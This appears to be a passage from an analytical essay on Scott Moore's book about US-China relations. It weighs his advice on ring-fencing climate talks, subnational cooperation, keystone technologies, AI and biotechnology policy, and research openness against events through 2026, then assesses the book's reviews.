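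During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

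About a week later, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two countries have much more contact than in 2022, and an emergency channel is useful even between enemies, but this falls well short of the shared rules Moore wanted. He had worried about whether China would take part responsibly, but in public Trump is now more reluctant than Xi. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expected Washington's hostility to global AI governance to give China more influence in international organizations, though those organizations might matter less.

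Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the subject of a separate dispute. In early 2025 OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing it to OpenAI's models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. By the time Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, each side was accusing the other, according to Sinica. A shared norm could settle the dispute only if both sides first agreed that there was something wrong with the practice.

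In biotechnology, American policy has moved away from Moore's advice. He and Coplin warned in 2022 that "to decouple is to risk missing out", because US and Chinese firms license each other's drugs and a breakthrough rarely keeps one country ahead for long. In 2024 members of Congress tried to shut WuXi, a Chinese group that does research and manufacturing for American drug companies, out of the US market. Shares in two of its companies fell by about 45 and 65 percent, and Moore told The Wire China that the effects would last for years. In December 2025 Congress put a version of the BIOSECURE Act into the annual defence bill. The act limits federal business with Chinese biotechnology firms deemed a security risk.

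Some legislators want to go further and restrict American investment in Chinese biotechnology. STAT's *A prominent VC explains why she's against U.S. restrictions on investment* describes a push to add biotechnology to the COINS Act, a law on investment abroad, which could bring licensing deals under federal review. In June 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked Bessent to prohibit such investment. According to Gong and Hu's *Unwise to Restrict Investment in China's Biotech Sector* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, his chief example was a partnership worth up to $15.2 billion between Bristol Myers Squibb and China's Hengrui Pharma. A deal of that size supports Moore's view that the two countries' biotechnology industries need each other. It also suggests that China has caught up faster than he expected in 2020, when he saw "little reason to believe"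 that the United States would lose its edge.

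## How Moore would work with a rival, and what reviewers made of it

Moore doesn't expect Washington and Beijing to trust each other any time soon, and much of his practical advice is about what people can do without that trust.

### Ring-fencing and the Taiwan visit

Ring-fencing means keeping talks on a shared problem separate from disputes over issues like Taiwan or human rights. American officials tried for years to do this with climate. Moore told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that it seemed to work for a while, but came to "a pretty definitive end" in August 2022. That month Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims, and Beijing suspended climate talks with the United States as one of several reprisals.

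Moore's interviewer, the climate policy scholar Angel Hsu, described ring-fencing as one of two lessons in the book's conclusion. She didn't make clear whether the book recommends it or warns against relying on it, but Moore's remarks amount to a warning. Ring-fencing only works if both governments want it to. American officials plainly valued the climate talks, so suspending them was an easy way for Beijing to punish Washington.

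The break was shorter than "definitive end" suggests. Informal contacts continued, and Beijing had lifted the suspension by the time Moore spoke to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy in 2023. The two countries' climate envoys met in California that November. According to the news site Rappler, they relaunched a joint working group and supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030. Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action* records that the group met in Washington in May 2024 and that its agenda included methane, deforestation and work between provinces, states and cities.

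A change of policy in Washington was the bigger setback. By June 2026 other governments were preparing for the year's UN climate negotiations without the United States. China's environment minister told them the process would not "stop, or even slow down", according to AsiaOne's *Climate fight will not stall because certain countries drop out, China says* (2026). When Trump hosted Xi in September, the main results concerned trade, investment and AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

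Ring-fencing a subject to protect it from other disputes can't make a government care about it. The leaders still discuss energy, but mostly oil. Chandrasekhar (2026), in *DeBriefed 15 May 2026*, reported that American officials had raised the prospect of selling more oil to China. In November Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin agreed to increase supplies of refined petroleum products, though without details or a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). The same month COP31, the UN climate conference, ended without a formal pact.

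In 2022 Moore was fairly relaxed about the prospect of less diplomacy. He told the National Committee that both countries had set ambitious goals at home and that the focus was shifting "as it should, to national action". His view has proved more accurate for China than for the United States. According to Carbon Brief, the International Energy Agency now expects China's energy emissions to peak before 2030 and to fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035 under its stated policies.

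### Cities, companies and universities

Where national governments are stuck, Moore wants cities, provinces, companies, universities and laboratories to lead. His example comes from his time at the State Department, which hosted what he recalls as the first US–China climate summit for local leaders. The diplomats had to work with people such as the mayor of Wichita, Kansas, and Moore suspects the city and the department had never dealt with each other before. He thinks democracies are bad at this kind of coordination and should spend much more on it. He suggests building codes, urban planning and city power grids as good subjects for cooperation, since they can have a large effect on emissions.

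These contacts can continue when national ones stop. Hsu pointed out that during Trump's first term Jerry Brown of California went to China and discussed climate with Xi. Such contacts have also influenced policy. Several Chinese provinces drew on California's experience when they set up emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute.

When Susan Jakes, interviewing Moore for ChinaFile, argued that such talks go nowhere unless national governments are open to the results, he conceded that the unofficial route is "second-best" but said people have to start where there is an opening. He had made much the same point to the National Committee about local climate work, which he hopes will help bring about national action and international agreements.

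AI is the best recent test of that hope. American and Chinese experts had been meeting unofficially since 2019, and their governments set up an official dialogue in 2026. That order fits Moore's argument but doesn't show that the experts persuaded anyone. In August 2026, participants at a semi-official meeting in Beijing called for cooperation on AI, health care and food security, and between local governments. According to Xinhua's *China, US hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026), they also spoke of carrying out what the two presidents had already agreed, so in this case the experts seem to have followed the leaders.

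The same meeting raises a problem that Jakes didn't mention. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) explains that "Track 1.5" is diplomats' jargon for talks that fall between official (Track 1) and purely private (Track 2) ones. One of the meeting's hosts was the Communist Party's International Department. An American mayor can defy Washington on climate, as many did under Trump, but a Chinese mayor whose promotion depends on the party has much less freedom. American cities and universities that work with Chinese partners are therefore partly dealing with the Chinese state. That may make an agreement more likely to last, but it makes the unofficial route less useful for getting around the two governments.

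### Open trade and a few protected technologies

Moore opposes decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, investment and research ties between the United States and China. According to Asian Review of Books, he thinks the West should encourage all three and keep only a handful of "keystone" technologies under domestic control. One of his arguments is that American firms with access to the Chinese market, such as makers of drugs or green technology, can spread their costs over many more customers, which helps consumers and shareholders at home.

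A panellist at a Stanford event made a similar argument in REAP's *China's Innovative Capacity Is Underestimated*. He said the United States would lose Chinese customers, feedback from Chinese engineers, and the scale that keeps innovation moving quickly. Moore went further, telling the National Committee that the United States had gained more than China from their dealings in most material areas. He was answering a question about clean energy and climate policy, where his claim is hard to believe given how far Chinese firms dominate clean energy manufacturing.

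The keystone idea is sensible, but nearly everything depends on which technologies make the list. A short list would have few drawbacks, but many industries can plausibly claim to be vital, and few politicians want to explain why they left one out. Moore and Coplin argued for openness in biotechnology in 2022, and Congress has since moved toward restrictions. AI poses a different problem because it is an obvious candidate for protection and also a field where Moore wants shared rules. The two aims are compatible if the rules cover dangerous uses and not designs. Even so, officials guarding a technology won't be eager to tell a rival what it can do.

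### Research and talent

Moore's case for openness is easiest to check in research. He links foreign co-authors to better work, but this may partly reflect selection, since strong researchers attract such co-authors more easily. What happened to research as relations worsened is more informative.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found that scientists in China began to cite American research less, while American citations of Chinese work stayed about the same on average. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States produced 8 to 11 percent less and were 10 percent more likely to leave. Researchers based in China showed no similar fall in output. Formal policy changes couldn't explain all of this, and the economists attribute it to a chilling effect from perceived hostility. This is good evidence for Moore's view that tension is harmful, and here it seems to have harmed the United States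 more.

It hasn't produced a mass departure, though. More than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the figure is about 83 percent, according to SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford research brief. China has been recruiting scientists abroad since 2006, so American hostility can't explain the whole decline.

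*The Rise of China and the Global Production of Scientific Knowledge* (Ku and Mu, 2025) uses publication data from 1980 to 2020 to examine how China's scientific rise affected research universities around the world. It found a positive net effect in chemistry, engineering and materials science, and a negative one in clinical and life sciences. The negative result is awkward for Moore, who puts so much weight on biotechnology. However, the study measured the effect of China's growing research strength, not the effect of working with Chinese colleagues.

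The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that if the United States became less open, it would have to pay to replace the graduate students and postdoctoral researchers that openness has supplied. It sees little evidence that anyone is investing enough to do so.

### Standards, and changes that China might want

Moore also wants democracies to do more to shape international standards in fields such as communications and biosafety. The reviewer for Asian Review of Books uses 5G as an example, but gives the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and its Chinese leaders too much credit for standards that suited Huawei. An industry partnership called 3GPP wrote the technical specifications, mostly through the work of company engineers, and finished the first full version in 2018. The ITU set the performance requirements and later approved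 the result.

Given this correction, Huawei's engineers and patents probably mattered more than the nationality of the ITU's leaders. A government that wants more influence should therefore worry less about who runs the agency and more about whether its own firms bring good proposals. This fits Moore's view that companies should lead, but it conflicts with decoupling, because firms can't agree on a common standard without discussing technology with their Chinese competitors.

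Moore advises caution in seeking changes inside China. According to the same reviewer, he thinks foreigners should first make sure that a proposal has a "viable Chinese constituency", meaning people in China who want it and have some chance of getting it. Adapting to a warmer world looks like a good candidate. Moore told the National Committee that China is far more exposed to climate risks than most people realize, and that the heat wave of summer 2022 was by many measures the most severe on record anywhere. The accompanying drought hurt industrial production. The *Book a talk* page on Moore's website also lists a 2023 article he wrote with Eyck Freymann on the two countries' shared interest in rules for climate experimentation.

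This rule is more realistic than Clinton's hopes in 1998, but the party decides which groups in China may organize, so it strongly influences which proposals have supporters. Someone who followed the rule strictly would have little to say about Xinjiang.

### The reviews

Carla Freeman, a China specialist, wrote the most useful review, for the journal *Pacific Affairs*. The bookseller Fishpond quotes her as calling the book's discussion timely and of interest to policymakers and scholars, and she also praised its readable prose and careful documentation. Her main complaint is that Moore mostly treats China as a single actor and makes little use of four decades of research on the agencies, local governments and state companies that influence its policies. Before reviewing the book, Freeman was one of two panellists at its online launch in September 2022, CSIS's *Book Event* (2022), an overlap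 that is common in a small field.

Moore would probably be surprised by Freeman's criticism. He complained to ChinaFile about a "reductionist view of what and who China is", and said that American policy circles wrongly speak of Chinese technology firms and the party as one entity. Oxford University Press describes today's China as "more like a network than a nation-state". But Moore can believe that China has many actors without using them to explain what it does. When he explains Chinese environmental policy in interviews, he gives most weight to the party's fear of protest, although he has also described how much freedom local officials have. The criticism also matters for Moore's advice, because anyone who wants to work with Chinese cities and firms needs to know which of them have room to act.

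Her version of his climate argument is also milder than the one he gives in interviews. She says Moore thinks cooperation on climate is generally preferable to competition, and that virtuous competition is also possible. If she is right, he overstated his book's argument when he spoke to ChinaFile.

The review in Asian Review of Books is favourable throughout. The reviewer praises Moore's eye for detail, singling out the 5G story among other examples, and his use of sources that few Westerners read, such as the party journal *Qiushi*. The reviewer also finds the book accessible and rigorous. The review is a helpful guide to Moore's recommendations, but the reviewer hardly tests them.

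Baiq Wardhani (2025), a professor of international relations at Universitas Airlangga in Indonesia, raises the most basic objection in *Book Review*. She recommends the book but thinks Moore may overrate sustainability and play down military power. She points to China's rapid military modernization, its conduct in the South China Sea and its threats toward Taiwan.

Her review is not reliable evidence of what Moore wrote. The chapter titles she lists don't match those in the library catalogue or the publisher's table of contents, and she discusses at length a case study of the Pacific Islands, covering tuna fishing and seabed minerals, that appears in no other account of the book. She also says the book came out in 2023, although her own heading gives 2022. The date matters less, since the publisher's Indian listing is dated February 2023.

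The objection about military power can still be judged separately. Moore told ChinaFile that trade, geopolitical rivalry and military competition are all important, and that sustainability and technology will shape any crisis over Taiwan. Yet the reverse happened in his own best example, when a dispute over Taiwan stopped the climate talks. Wardhani's view that sustainability adds a layer to traditional power politics without replacing it fits that episode better than Moore's does.

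M. G. Roskin also reviewed the book for CHOICE, a magazine for academic librarians. In a line quoted by the bookseller Fishpond, Roskin called it "an important read for diplomats and policy planners as well as students". Booksellers quote the most favorable lines, so we can't tell much from this one about any reservations Roskin had.

The endorsements on the same page are advertising and deserve less weight than the reviews, but they show that Moore's argument appealed to people who disagree about China. H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser and a well-known hawk, welcomed the book. So did Craig Allen, then head of a council representing American companies that do business in China. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, praised Moore for rejecting the choice between pure competition and pure cooperation on climate, which is close to Freeman's milder reading.
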